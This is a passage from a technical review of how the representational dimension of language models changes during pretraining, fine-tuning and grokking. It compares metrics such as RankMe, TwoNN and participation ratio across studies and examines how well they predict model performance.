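3. Variance concentrates again in the strongest directions, and RankMe falls. They call this the compression-seeking phase.

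The collapse coincides with the warm-up, the opening part of training in which the learning rate rises to its peak. In Pythia, the warm-up covers about 3 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, or about 1,430 of 143,000 steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the checkpoint at step 1,000 still produced repetitive text with little connection to the prompt. That model trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens and went through a further expansion and compression late in its run, so the number of phases isn't fixed at three.

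The phases were not visible in the loss, which fell almost steadily throughout. They also appeared in intermediate layers and remained when the number of texts, their length or the dataset changed. *Learning is Forgetting*, which used information measures instead of a spectrum, also found expansion followed by compression in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, but not in the 1-billion-parameter model.

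*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall of RankMe in newly trained models. The timing and size of the reversal differed across groups of layers, so when compression starts depends on the layer.

### What the phases coincide with

Li and colleagues looked for abilities that change along with the geometry. They first measured how closely a model's predictions follow short phrases in its training data by comparing them with the predictions of an "∞-gram" model. The ∞-gram model finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, about 89% of these endings were at most five tokens long. The rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the answers rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

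Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both the expansion and the compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly, mostly during the compression. Li and colleagues conclude that a model learns short phrases during the expansion and learns to use longer contexts during the compression.

The timing supports the first half of this claim better than the second. TriviaQA questions ask about particular facts, many of them rare, so late improvement may reflect learning rare facts rather than using long contexts. Some of the suddenness may also come from the scoring. If a model gives each token of a four-token answer a probability of 0.5, it produces the whole answer 6% of the time. Raising the probability to 0.8 per token increases that to 41%.

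Li and colleagues also correlated SciQ accuracy with RankMe and the decay exponent across each model's checkpoints. The correlations ranged from −0.62 to −0.89 for RankMe and from 0.54 to 0.84 for the decay exponent, so more accurate checkpoints tended to have more concentrated variance. But accuracy rises in both phases while RankMe first rises and then falls, so the sign of RankMe's correlation with accuracy depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase.

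Suppose accuracy improves at each of ten checkpoints while RankMe goes 40, 60, 80, 75, 70, 65, 55, 50, 45, 35. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and RankMe is −0.44 over all ten checkpoints but 0.6 over the first five. The published p-values are very small, but they correspond to only about 20 checkpoints for each Pythia model, and their calculation assumes that the checkpoints are independent. Successive checkpoints of the same network are not independent.

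In another experiment, on fully trained models, Li and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions from Pythia-1B's hidden states. SciQ accuracy barely changed, from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept only those ten, it dropped to 0.225, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy went from 0.970 to 0.966 without the ten strongest directions and to 0.155 with only those ten. They take this as a reason to use measures that cover the whole spectrum. It also makes the compression harder to interpret, because RankMe falls when the strongest directions take a larger share of the variance, and SciQ accuracy seems to depend little on those directions.

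To explain the phases, they built a small model in which one linear map turns inputs into features and another turns features into scores for each class. Some classes were more common than others, and there were fewer features than classes, just as a language model's representations have far fewer coordinates than its vocabulary has words. Gradient descent first separated the common classes, then spread the features out, and later separated the rare classes. Each direction grew at a rate proportional to its current strength, so the strongest directions gained most and effective rank fell.

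The compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, when there were enough features for the classes, or when squared error replaced the usual loss. These controls show what causes the compression in the small model. A language model has the same ingredients, but it also has attention, many layers and a changing learning rate, any of which could produce a similar curve. Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

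### After pretraining

Developers usually train a pretrained model further before releasing it as an assistant. Li and colleagues followed RankMe through three such stages in Tülu 3.1, which starts from Llama-3.1-8B:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to instructions. RankMe rose steadily.
- In direct preference optimisation, the model learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. RankMe rose again.
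- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model earns a reward when a program confirms its answer, for instance to a mathematics problem. RankMe fell steadily.

For the last stage, reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues compared checkpoints on competition mathematics. When a model could submit 16 answers to a problem and needed one to be right, the checkpoint after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning did better than the one from before that stage, but with 256 answers the earlier checkpoint did better. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes good answers more frequent but reduces their variety, and Li and colleagues connect the lost variety to the lower RankMe. But each stage changed the data and the training objective as well as the geometry, and the stages came in one fixed order, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

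In the same study, successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B were fine-tuned on a set of assistant dialogues. Checkpoints with more pretraining had a lower loss on similar dialogues, but their loss on a different set stopped improving or got slightly worse. They also had a higher RankMe in this comparison, so the compression phase in this model was not a steady decline towards the end.

*Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) found that post-training usually has little effect on a different metric, how unevenly PCA dimension is spread across a model's layers. In OLMo-2-7B, this unevenness fell by 53% from its peak during the main stage of pretraining. Post-training changed it by no more than 10% in the models examined, except in those trained to imitate another model's outputs. Versions of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for code and mathematics differed from their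 base by −0.1% and 4.8%. This result and the previous one can both be correct, because the dimension could rise in every layer without changing how evenly it is spread.

### Intrinsic dimension and the choice of layer

*The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) used TwoNN instead of a linear measure. It followed four sizes of BLOOM (from 560 million to 7 billion parameters), Pythia-2.8B and TinyLlama-1.1B. The measurements used token vectors from Wikipedia in shuffled batches of at least 4,096. The dimension, averaged over layers, rose sharply early in training and declined later. Two other estimators based on nearby points gave correlated results. The turning points showed no connection with the length of the warm-up.

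They also measured anisotropy, the share of variance along the strongest direction, which grew during training and then stabilised. Early in the run, before the dimension peaks, the cloud therefore becomes simpler by anisotropy, because more of its variance lies along one line, but more complex by TwoNN. This can happen because stretching a cloud along one direction need not change how points lie relative to their closest neighbours.

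Averaging over layers can hide opposite trends. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* gives TwoNN for each of the 16 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model at five checkpoints, using 5,000 token vectors each time. The table shows three of the layers, with the average and the highest value over all 16.

| Step | Layer 3 | Layer 10 | Layer 16 | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.1 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.1 | 13.0 |
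| 4,000 | 4.3 | 14.3 | 10.1 | 9.5 | 14.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.8 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 14.0 |
| 16,000 | 5.0 | 13.3 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| 20,000 | 5.1 | 12.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 12.8 |

The dimension rises throughout training in layer 3, rises and then falls in layer 10, and falls throughout in layer 16. The average across layers has the same shape as the curves of Razzhigaev and colleagues. Measuring only the last layer of this model would show steady compression.

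The choice even affects the comparison of the first and last checkpoints. The checkpoint at step 20,000 is more complex than the one at step 2,000 when measured at layer 3 or by the average, but less complex when measured at layer 16 or by the highest value. The differences in the average and the highest value are small (0.1 and 0.2) and could be noise, since there is only one sample per checkpoint. The trends in layers 3 and 16 are much larger.

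### Lining up the curves

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured the participation ratio of token vectors at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, starting at step 0. They computed the ratio separately for each of 96 long documents, then took the median over the later layers and over documents. The ratio dropped sharply, recovered, and fell again late in training.

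The table below compares this study with the others. Its last column describes dimension, so for Li and colleagues it shows how RankMe, rather than the decay exponent, changes during training.

| Study | Metric | Vectors | Layers | Text | First checkpoint | Course of dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (BERT) | TwoNN, cosine distance | Start marker | Not specified | Not specified | Before the structure onset | Falls, rises briefly, falls |
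| Li and colleagues (Pythia, OLMo-2) | RankMe, decay exponent | Last token | Last | Web texts | During warm-up | Falls, rises, falls |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues (BLOOM, Pythia, TinyLlama) | TwoNN | All tokens | Average | Wikipedia | Before the peak | Rises, falls |
| *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (8B model) | TwoNN | All tokens | Each | Held-out text | Step 2,000 | Depends on layer |
| Song and colleagues (Pythia-1.4B) | Participation ratio | Tokens of one document | Later half | Books, papers, reports | Step 0 | Falls, recovers, falls |
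| Lee and colleagues (Pythia) | TwoNN, PCA | Last token | Each | Artificial sentences | Step 0 | Drops before step 1,000, then settles |

Studies disagree most obviously on whether dimension falls or rises at first, and the timing of the first checkpoint could explain much of the disagreement. In Pythia, the early collapse ends within a few thousand steps at most. Checkpoints that start later show only the rise and the final decline, the pattern Razzhigaev and colleagues report.

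*Learning to Read Out* (2026) shows how strongly the choice of starting checkpoint can affect results. It decomposes the matrix that maps Pythia-1B's final hidden states to token scores into a dictionary of features shared by many checkpoints. When the series included the first checkpoints, 24.1% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When the series for the same model began at step 256, only 0.02% did. This result concerns a weight matrix, but a dimension curve that starts late can miss an early phase just as easily.

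The first checkpoint can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also measured different kinds of cloud. Scrambling text had opposite effects on last-token clouds and clouds of all tokens, and the same could be true of training. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* describes the last-token dimension of Pythia as growing over training, whereas Razzhigaev and colleagues found a late decline with all tokens. Both studies applied neighbour-based estimators to Pythia, so neither the estimator nor the model family can account for this difference. It could come from the choice of tokens, layers or text.

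Li and colleagues and Song and colleagues both found a fall, a recovery and a late fall in Pythia, even though they used different linear measures, tokens, layers and texts, so the sequence probably doesn't come from any one of these choices. BERT's TwoNN curve follows the same sequence, but the resemblance may be superficial. The rise in BERT was brief and came after warm-up ended at step 10,000, while the expansion in Pythia and OLMo-2 was a long phase.

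### Timing and cause

Observing a training run can show the order of events, which can rule out some explanations. In Pythia, the match with short phrases peaks before the compression phase, so compression can't have caused that peak. But order alone can't confirm an explanation, because one change may follow another when both have a separate cause.

The learning rate is an obvious possible cause of these phases. It rises during the collapse and falls for most of the rest of training, when the later compression occurs. Razzhigaev and colleagues found no link to the warm-up, but that result doesn't test the effect of the later decline. Data order is another possible cause. All sizes of Pythia were trained on the same text in the same order, so five Pythia models with the same phases are not five independent confirmations.

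Checkpoint spacing again limits how precisely anyone can date a change. Song and colleagues found that the geometry of Pythia-1.4B's later layers shifted abruptly between steps 256 and 512, but no checkpoint was published between those steps.

Comparing when events occur in different models also requires a common unit of training time, and the choice of unit changes which phases line up. BERT's loss drops steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000, when it has read 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. Pythia has read that many at about steps 1,250 to 1,900, near the end of its warm-up. But BERT predicts only 15% of the tokens it reads, and Pythia has made the same number of predictions at steps 190 to 280, in the middle of the collapse.

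The metric's value also isn't enough to determine how far training has progressed. Song and colleagues combined the participation ratio with a second measure, which compares the distance between documents with the spread of tokens within them. At step 0, with random weights, the later layers of Pythia-1.4B already fell in the region that trained models occupy. They left it early in training and returned between steps 256 and 512. The untrained network was distinguishable because the change in its representations at one layer tended to carry over to the next, a tendency that almost vanished after step 512.

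Distinguishing causation from correlation requires a change to training, as in the BERT experiment. *Logic Before Language* added a stage of training on formal logical derivations before ordinary pretraining on language. During the compression phase, these models had a much lower RankMe than models without the extra stage. This is evidence that early training data can affect complexity much later. It doesn't show that lower complexity affects ability, since the extra stage could affect complexity and ability separately.

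## Fine-tuning and small training experiments

Fine-tuning a model or training a tiny one takes only hours, so researchers can repeat a run with several random seeds and measure the representations often. Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) ran four such experiments in *Less is More* and proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a model's performance tends to improve when the average local dimension of its representations falls.

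### Averaging TwoNN over neighbourhoods

Plain TwoNN takes one distance ratio from every point and fits a single dimension to all of them. The local version fits a separate dimension around each token:

1. Draw $M$ texts at random, run them through the model, and collect the vectors of all their tokens at one layer, usually the last.
2. Delete duplicate vectors and draw $N$ of the rest.
3. For each of these tokens, find its $L$ nearest neighbours among the $N$.
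4. Apply TwoNN to those neighbours alone, as if they were the whole point cloud.
5. Average the $N$ results.

For ordinary text, Ruppik and colleagues mostly used 7,000 texts, 60,000 tokens and 128 neighbours. A single estimate from 128 points has a statistical error of about 9%.

Even if every local estimate is right, their average differs from the plain TwoNN estimate, because plain TwoNN amounts to a harmonic mean and the local version takes the ordinary mean. In the earlier example of a cloud split evenly between 5-dimensional and 50-dimensional pieces, plain TwoNN gives about 9 and the local average is 27.5. If training moved every token onto 15-dimensional pieces, plain TwoNN would rise to 15 while the local average would fall to 15. Two researchers using "TwoNN" could therefore rank the same two checkpoints in opposite orders.

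### Fine-tuning on one kind of text

The first experiment used RoBERTa-base and MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues on practical matters such as booking a hotel. Ruppik and colleagues trained the model further on its original task, filling in blanks, for five epochs on 10,000 dialogue examples. They then used held-out dialogues to compare the model before and after this training.

On these dialogues, the mean local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations of the token estimates. If the estimates are normally distributed with the same spread in both models, a random token from the original model has a higher dimension than one from the fine-tuned model about 80% of the time. The difference was only 0.1 standard deviations on Wikipedia and 0.08 on Reddit comments, which puts that probability close to 50%. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on Reddit comments instead lowered the dimension on Reddit and barely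 changed it on dialogues, so the effect depends on the training text.

GPT-2-medium, an autoregressive model, behaved a little differently. Fine-tuning it on Wikipedia lowered the intrinsic dimension of its representations on Wikipedia text but raised it on Reddit and MultiWOZ. Whether the fine-tuned model is simpler or more complex than the original therefore depends on the text used to measure it.

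It is unclear what changed inside the neighbourhoods. With these settings, a word must make up more than about 0.2% of all tokens to fill a neighbourhood of 128 on its own. Fine-tuning may have changed how many neighbourhoods mix different words, and measuring Osman and colleagues' same-word fraction would show whether it did.

*Less is More* also tests how stable the estimates are, using only the original RoBERTa. With large enough samples, the mean hardly depended on the choice of texts or tokens. Hiding each token from the model, so that its vector came from context alone, gave similar values. Very small random noise made little difference, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of the 768 coordinates changed the estimate by more than 1. These checks show that a measurement on one model is repeatable, but not that a difference between two checkpoints keeps its sign when $L$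 changes.

### Dimension and delayed generalisation

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 197, 155 + 88 is 46, because 243 is 46 more than 197. A small network trained on part of the table of sums soon memorises that part, while its accuracy on the remaining sums stays low. Much later in training, that accuracy can rise sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this grokking, and it is convenient for studying compression because memorisation and generalisation happen at different times.

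Ruppik and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on between 10% and 50% of the 38,809 possible sums, with five seeds for each amount of data. They measured the local dimension on the training sums only, with 64 neighbours. The dimension rose during the first few thousand steps. In the runs with 10% or 15% of the sums, validation accuracy never rose sharply within 60,000 steps, and the dimension stayed mostly flat. In the runs that generalised, the dimension dropped substantially. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in both groups, so the dimension distinguished the runs that generalised from those that didn't when training accuracy could not.

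Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had already linked lower intrinsic dimension to generalisation in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (2022). They applied plain TwoNN to the last layer of 16 small transformers learning modular division. The lowest dimension reached in each run averaged 8.53 for the models that generalised and 16.16 for those that didn't.

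In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) nearly replicated the result of Ruppik and colleagues. They used three moduli (113, 149 and 197), five seeds, stronger weight decay and a shorter input format, and measured the local dimension on test sums instead of training sums. It rose to between 20 and 25 during memorisation, then fell sharply at the grokking step and settled near 5.

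### Does the drop come first?

Ruppik and colleagues write in their introduction that dimension "anticipates" grokking, but report in their results that it drops when validation accuracy starts to rise. Curves averaged over seeds can't show which comes first, because seeds grok at different times and both averages begin to move as soon as the earliest seed does. The plots of individual seeds are better evidence, and they also show the drop coinciding with the rise. A researcher without labelled validation data can therefore use the drop to detect that generalisation has begun, but not to predict it beforehand.

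Two other studies from 2026 report different orders for the fall in dimension and grokking. *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) tracked the participation ratio of hidden states in small networks. In the deepest layer, it fell below half its initial value after 15,000 to 25,000 steps, while grokking came after 250,000 to 500,000. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since Kazanskii counted a network as having grokked only once its test accuracy had stayed above 99.9% for 100 steps, which marks the end of the rise in accuracy. Kazanskii also writes that the dimension stayed high for most of training and collapsed near the transition, which is hard to reconcile with an early halving unless there were two separate falls.

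Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that the effective rank of the embedding weights kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after grokking. Two of Truong's networks, which differed slightly in how large their weights could grow, had effective ranks of about 46 and 48 at the grokking transition. After much longer training, the first, which had generalised only partially, was still at about 42, while the second had fallen to 12. Ranking the networks by simplicity at the transition would therefore have put the second network behind the first, even though it ended up simpler. The timing also depended on architecture. One transformer had completed 87% of its compression by the transition, while an otherwise identical one with an added normalisation step had completed 25%.

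| Study | Metric | Measured on | Timing of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | TwoNN | Hidden states | With the rise in accuracy, in some runs after a brief spike |
| Ruppik and colleagues | Local TwoNN | Hidden states, training sums | With the start of the rise |
| Tang and colleagues | Local TwoNN | Hidden states, test sums | At the grokking step |
| Kazanskii | Participation ratio | Hidden states | Long before accuracy is nearly perfect |
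| Truong | Effective rank | Embedding weights | Mostly after the rise in networks with normalisation |

The three studies that use neighbour-based estimates agree on the timing. Results differ when the metric changes or is computed on weights instead of hidden states.

### Forcing the dimension down

Kazanskii also intervened in training by adding a loss term that penalised any variance outside the $d^*$ strongest directions of each hidden layer. In modular addition, ordinary networks needed 362,000 steps on average to grok, while networks penalised from step 2,000 needed about 7,000 with the best settings. Values of $d^*$ from 16 to 64 worked well, while values of 8 or fewer gave slower and more erratic results. A very strong penalty could prevent grokking altogether.

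The penalty speeds up generalisation, but lower dimension may not be the reason. Generalisation was fastest on average with a limit of 64 directions, the loosest in the comparison. The penalty also shrinks the hidden states in the directions it acts on, and this shrinkage may help in much the same way as weight decay. Penalising variance equally in all directions would be a useful control.

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tested the same question on weights. Its experiments wrote a weight matrix as a product of two factors and compared versions whose rank was limited throughout training with a full-rank version. The results "point to compression as a signature of grokking rather than its cause". This doesn't contradict Kazanskii's speed-up, since a network with full-rank weight matrices can still produce hidden states that vary in few directions.

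### A plateau and a turning point

The other two experiments in *Less is More* used larger models and practical tasks. In dialogue state tracking, a model reads a conversation and records what the user wants, such as a cheap restaurant in the north of town. Ruppik and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-based tracker for 20 epochs with six seeds. The validation loss reached its minimum after about 7,500 batches, but the accuracy of the records kept improving and the local dimension kept falling. Both levelled off at about the same time, after roughly 25,000 batches.

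Longer runs suggest that a falling learning rate did not cause this plateau, although every measure will level off once a model's weights barely move. In 50-epoch runs, the dimension stabilised after about 20 epochs, when a learning rate that falls linearly to zero would still be at about 60% of its peak.

In the final experiment, a classifier built on BERT learned to assign one of seven emotions to each line of dialogue. The local dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 in the first epoch, then rose to about 8 over the following epochs. The validation loss also rose strongly after the first epoch, so the dimension was lowest just before the model began to overfit. The dimension followed the same pattern on the training, validation and test data, so a researcher could have seen it without any labels.

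Ruppik and colleagues measured accuracy with two versions of the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are correct. The version that weights each emotion by its frequency declined from the end of the second epoch, but the version that weights all emotions equally improved until about the third. The model was therefore still getting better at rare emotions while its dimension rose.

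The two experiments led to different conclusions about validation loss. In dialogue tracking, the dimension kept falling after the loss had reached its minimum, and Ruppik and colleagues conclude that the loss was misleading. In emotion recognition, the dimension began to rise at about the same time as the loss, and they conclude that the model was overfitting. Both models improved as the dimension fell, but stopping training at the lowest dimension would have left the emotion classifier worse at recognizing rare classes.

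### Fine-tuning compared with examples in the prompt

A model can also learn a task through in-context learning, where the prompt includes a few solved examples and the model's weights don't change. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, compared this with fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, on eight tasks and four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They applied plain TwoNN to the last tokens of 5,000 prompts and averaged over layers. The table gives accuracies averaged over the four models.

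| Task | No examples | 5 examples | 10 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.685 | 0.807 | 0.832 | 0.944 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 0.374 | 0.414 | 0.431 | 0.676 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.199 | 0.470 | 0.492 | 0.500 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.449 | 0.524 | 0.531 | 0.542 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.618 | 0.720 |
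| Intrinsic dimension | Baseline | Higher | Higher | Near baseline |

Across the whole table, lower dimension doesn't go with better performance. Fine-tuned models had a lower dimension than models given five or ten examples and were more accurate, as the rule of thumb would suggest. But models given no examples had about the same dimension as the fine-tuned ones and were the least accurate of all, and adding five examples raised both dimension and accuracy.

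In the comparison with in-context learning, the input text also differs. Each in-context prompt contained its own random selection of examples, and the last token's vector can depend on all of them. The added variation between prompts could raise the dimension by itself.

In a further experiment with 0 to 20 examples, the number of examples that gave the highest intrinsic dimension also gave the best or nearly the best accuracy in five of six cases. Janapati and Ji suggest using this peak in dimension to choose how many examples to include. However, accuracy usually levelled off as they added examples, so many other choices would also have given close to the best accuracy.

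Janapati and Ji's 15-epoch fine-tuning run compares one model with itself on fixed text, which makes it the closest parallel to *Less is More*. The dimension sometimes fell at first and then generally rose, like that of the emotion classifier. Large gains in validation accuracy sometimes came with a drop in dimension. They found that models tended to overfit after four epochs, so much of the later rise happened during overfitting.

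*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) had found a different order. In Llama-3-8B on MMLU, which Janapati and Ji also tested, the intrinsic dimension peaked at 14 without examples, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was about as accurate as the model given five examples, so accuracy can't explain the gap between 16.5 and 21.

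Several choices could account for the conflict. Doimo and colleagues used GRIDE with the 16th and 32nd neighbours and reported the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension, while Janapati and Ji used the first two neighbours and averaged over layers. Doimo and colleagues also took their examples from a set with five per subject, and with these the prompts formed clusters in the early layers that largely matched the subjects. Janapati and Ji drew their examples at random from their training set. They compared TwoNN with the MLE with 50 neighbours and found a correlation of 0.7, but that leaves about half the variance unexplained, which is enough to reverse a difference of a few dimensions.

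### From one model to several

The main strength of the fine-tuning and grokking experiments is that they compare a model with itself on fixed text. The width, tokeniser, layer and sample stay constant, so a change in dimension must come from the weights. Ruppik and colleagues warn against comparing dimension values directly between architectures.

The relationship between intrinsic dimension and accuracy within each model can reverse between models. Suppose fine-tuning lowers model A's dimension from 14 to 10 and raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%, while model B's dimension falls from 9 to 7 and its accuracy rises from 50% to 65%. Accuracy rises as dimension falls in both models, but after fine-tuning, B has both the lower dimension and the lower accuracy.

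The pattern can fail even when the architecture stays the same. Brown and colleagues trained many copies of one image classifier with different amounts of weight decay or dropout, which both discourage overfitting. Stronger settings lowered the last layer's dimension throughout the range, but validation accuracy improved only up to a point and then fell. The networks still fitted their training data almost perfectly. Beyond that point, the highest dimension in any layer, which occurred early in the network, fell quickly. Brown and colleagues suggest that the early layers were no longer extracting enough varied features. The ratio of this peak to the last layer's dimension was a better guide to accuracy, with higher ratios tending to accompany higher accuracy.

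## Do the metrics predict performance across many models?

Brown and colleagues compared copies of one architecture. Comparing different models is harder because they vary in size, training data and training settings as well as in dimension. Even if Schulte and Rügamer are right that the estimates can't reflect true dimension, the estimates could still rank models correctly.

### Low dimension in the last layer

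The idea that better models have a lower dimension comes largely from research on image classifiers. In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues found a clear negative correlation between a classifier's accuracy on new images and the ID of its last layer. According to the summary in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026), that ID was at least ten times smaller than the number of coordinates.

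Joshi and colleagues looked for the same relationship in language models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and took the vector at the last token, from which the model predicts its answer. Their last-layer figures describe the MLP's output, which is added to the hidden state, and not the hidden state itself. The table gives Spearman correlations between this ID and accuracy. The middle column is recalculated from their published values without Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

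| Task | Six Llama models | Without Llama-3-8B-Instruct | All models better than guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST2) | −0.94 | −0.90 | −0.66 |
| Sentiment (Rotten Tomatoes) | −0.77 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| News topics | −0.77 | −0.60 | −0.12 |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | −0.54 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| MMLU, science | −0.37 | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| MMLU, humanities | −0.26 | 0.30 | −0.29 |
| MMLU, social sciences | −0.14 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
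| MMLU, other subjects | −0.41 | 0.05 | −0.18 |

Within the Llama family, lower ID goes with higher accuracy on every task. But on the four MMLU tasks, this pattern depends entirely on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has the lowest ID and the highest accuracy on all eight tasks. This model is Llama-3-8B with extra training in following instructions. On SST2, its accuracy is 80% and its ID is 9.7, compared with 63% and 17.4 for Llama-3-8B. The extra training may have changed both accuracy and ID without one causing the other.

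Joshi and colleagues write that the correlation disappears when they include every model that beats guessing. It does for most tasks, but not for the two sentiment tasks or a second test of cause and effect, where the correlation was −0.71. They conclude that last-layer ID is a very weak proxy for performance.

### An earlier peak in better language models

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* looks at the middle of the network instead. It compares OPT, Llama, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters on three text collections. For each of the 15 combinations of model and text collection, the researchers recorded the average surprisal, the height of the mid-layer ID peak and the layer where the peak began.

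Models with lower surprisal had earlier peaks, with a Spearman correlation of 0.65 between surprisal and peak onset (p = 0.01). They also tended to have higher peaks, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.46 (p = 0.09). The researchers suggest that the peak marks the point where a model has completed its first full analysis of the text, so an early peak leaves more layers for refining the prediction. Better models may have a higher dimension in the middle layers but a lower one in the last layers, where the correlation has the opposite sign.

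All five models have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 coordinates, so neither depth nor width can explain the result. But five models is a small sample. The p-values treat the 15 combinations as independent, although the three points from each model are likely to resemble each other. With five independent points, chance alone would give a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, 23% of the time.

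One model, OPT, could also produce much of the correlation. Its peak began at about layer 17, while the other models' peaks began at about layer 6 or 7. If OPT also had the highest surprisal on all three collections, the expected correlation would be 0.48 even with no relationship among the other 12 points. The models also have different vocabularies, and a model that splits text into longer tokens tends to have higher surprisal per token, even if it predicts the text equally well.

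### Self-supervised image models

The largest positive result is for image models trained without labels. *IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) compared 33 pretrained models from 14 training methods, using linear probes to measure performance. It estimated ID from the length of the shortest network connecting all the points, as Pedashenko and colleagues did for texts.

Models with lower ID had higher accuracy on four image collections, with Spearman correlations of about −0.8 between ID and accuracy. The ID measured on one collection, ImageNet, also predicted accuracy on others. To explain this, Mordacq and colleagues cite a bound on the error proportional to $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of labelled examples and $d$ is the dimension. With a million examples, this factor is 0.25 for 10 dimensions and 0.50 for 20. The same number of examples fills a lower-dimensional space more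 densely, so a new image is more likely to have a labelled one close by. But the bound is only an upper limit, so two models with the same ID can have different errors. The models also differ in size and training data, which could affect ID and accuracy separately.

RankMe's correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.49, while ID's was −0.74, so the more accurate models tended to be simpler by ID and more complex by RankMe. ID also fell while RankMe rose during the training of one model. Mordacq and colleagues explain that a curve winding through many directions can have a low ID and a high RankMe. RankMe also can't exceed the number of coordinates, which makes it a poor way to compare models of different widths.

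They then compared versions of a model trained with different settings and picked the one with the lowest ID or the highest RankMe. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of each chosen version for three training methods, VICReg, DINO and I-JEPA.

| Versions compared | Range of accuracies (%) | Lowest ID | Highest RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, all settings | 37.5–69.1 | 65.5 | 69.1 |
| VICReg, learning rate only | 62.2–66.5 | 62.3 | 66.5 |
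| DINO, all settings | 48.4–69.1 | 65.5 | 63.6 |
| I-JEPA, all settings | 49.0–66.5 | 66.4 | 61.9 |
| I-JEPA, learning rate only | 61.9–66.4 | 66.4 | 61.9 |

When only VICReg's learning rate varied, selecting by ID gave nearly the worst version and selecting by RankMe gave the best. The reverse happened when only I-JEPA's learning rate varied. RankMe may have an advantage with VICReg because VICReg's training objective directly rewards representations that spread over many directions. Even a metric that correlates strongly with accuracy across 33 models can fail to identify the best of a few versions of one model.

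### How an average can hide failures

Researchers faced this problem earlier, when they tested whether complexity measures predict the generalisation gap of image networks. Training settings were a major difficulty. For example, if greater depth changes both a measure and the gap, the two will correlate across networks of different depths even if the measure doesn't influence the gap.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* illustrates this with an imaginary measure that ranks networks by depth and breaks ties at random. Across all the networks, its Kendall's tau with the gap would be 0.362, which looks like a modest success. The researchers also calculated tau within small groups of networks that differed in only one of seven settings, such as depth, width or batch size, and averaged the results. The imaginary measure then scored only 0.11, because it predicts the effect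 of only one setting.

Several real measures did badly in these tests. Many measures based on the size of the weights correlated negatively with the generalisation gap, so networks that scored as more complex tended to generalise better. Measures of sharpness, which describe how quickly the loss rises when the weights change, did best overall.

A measure can have a good average across settings and still fail completely on one of them. Suppose it orders 95% of pairs correctly when the networks differ in data, batch size, learning rate or weight decay, but gets every pair wrong when they differ in depth. Its average over the five settings is 76%, equivalent to a tau of 0.52, yet someone using it to choose between two depths would always pick the wrong one.

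Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst case instead. They trained thousands of image networks with different widths, depths, learning rates and amounts of data, and tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs. For each kind of change, they counted how often a measure predicted the wrong direction for the gap. Every measure was wrong 100% of the time under at least one change.

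The detailed results were more encouraging, with most measures reliably predicting the effect of more training data. Measures based on weight norms were better than others at predicting the effect of the learning rate, but none did well at predicting the effects of width and depth. Dziugaite and colleagues want studies to show where a measure stops working, but they don't require it to work under every change, since even a useful theory has limits.

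### Rank and loss in 108 small language models

Kulkarni and colleagues made a similar test possible for language models by training 108 models based on the OLMo design, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embedding tables. Each of the six sizes had 18 versions, trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens with different batch sizes, weight decay, learning rates and learning-rate schedules. Most comparisons varied one setting at a time.

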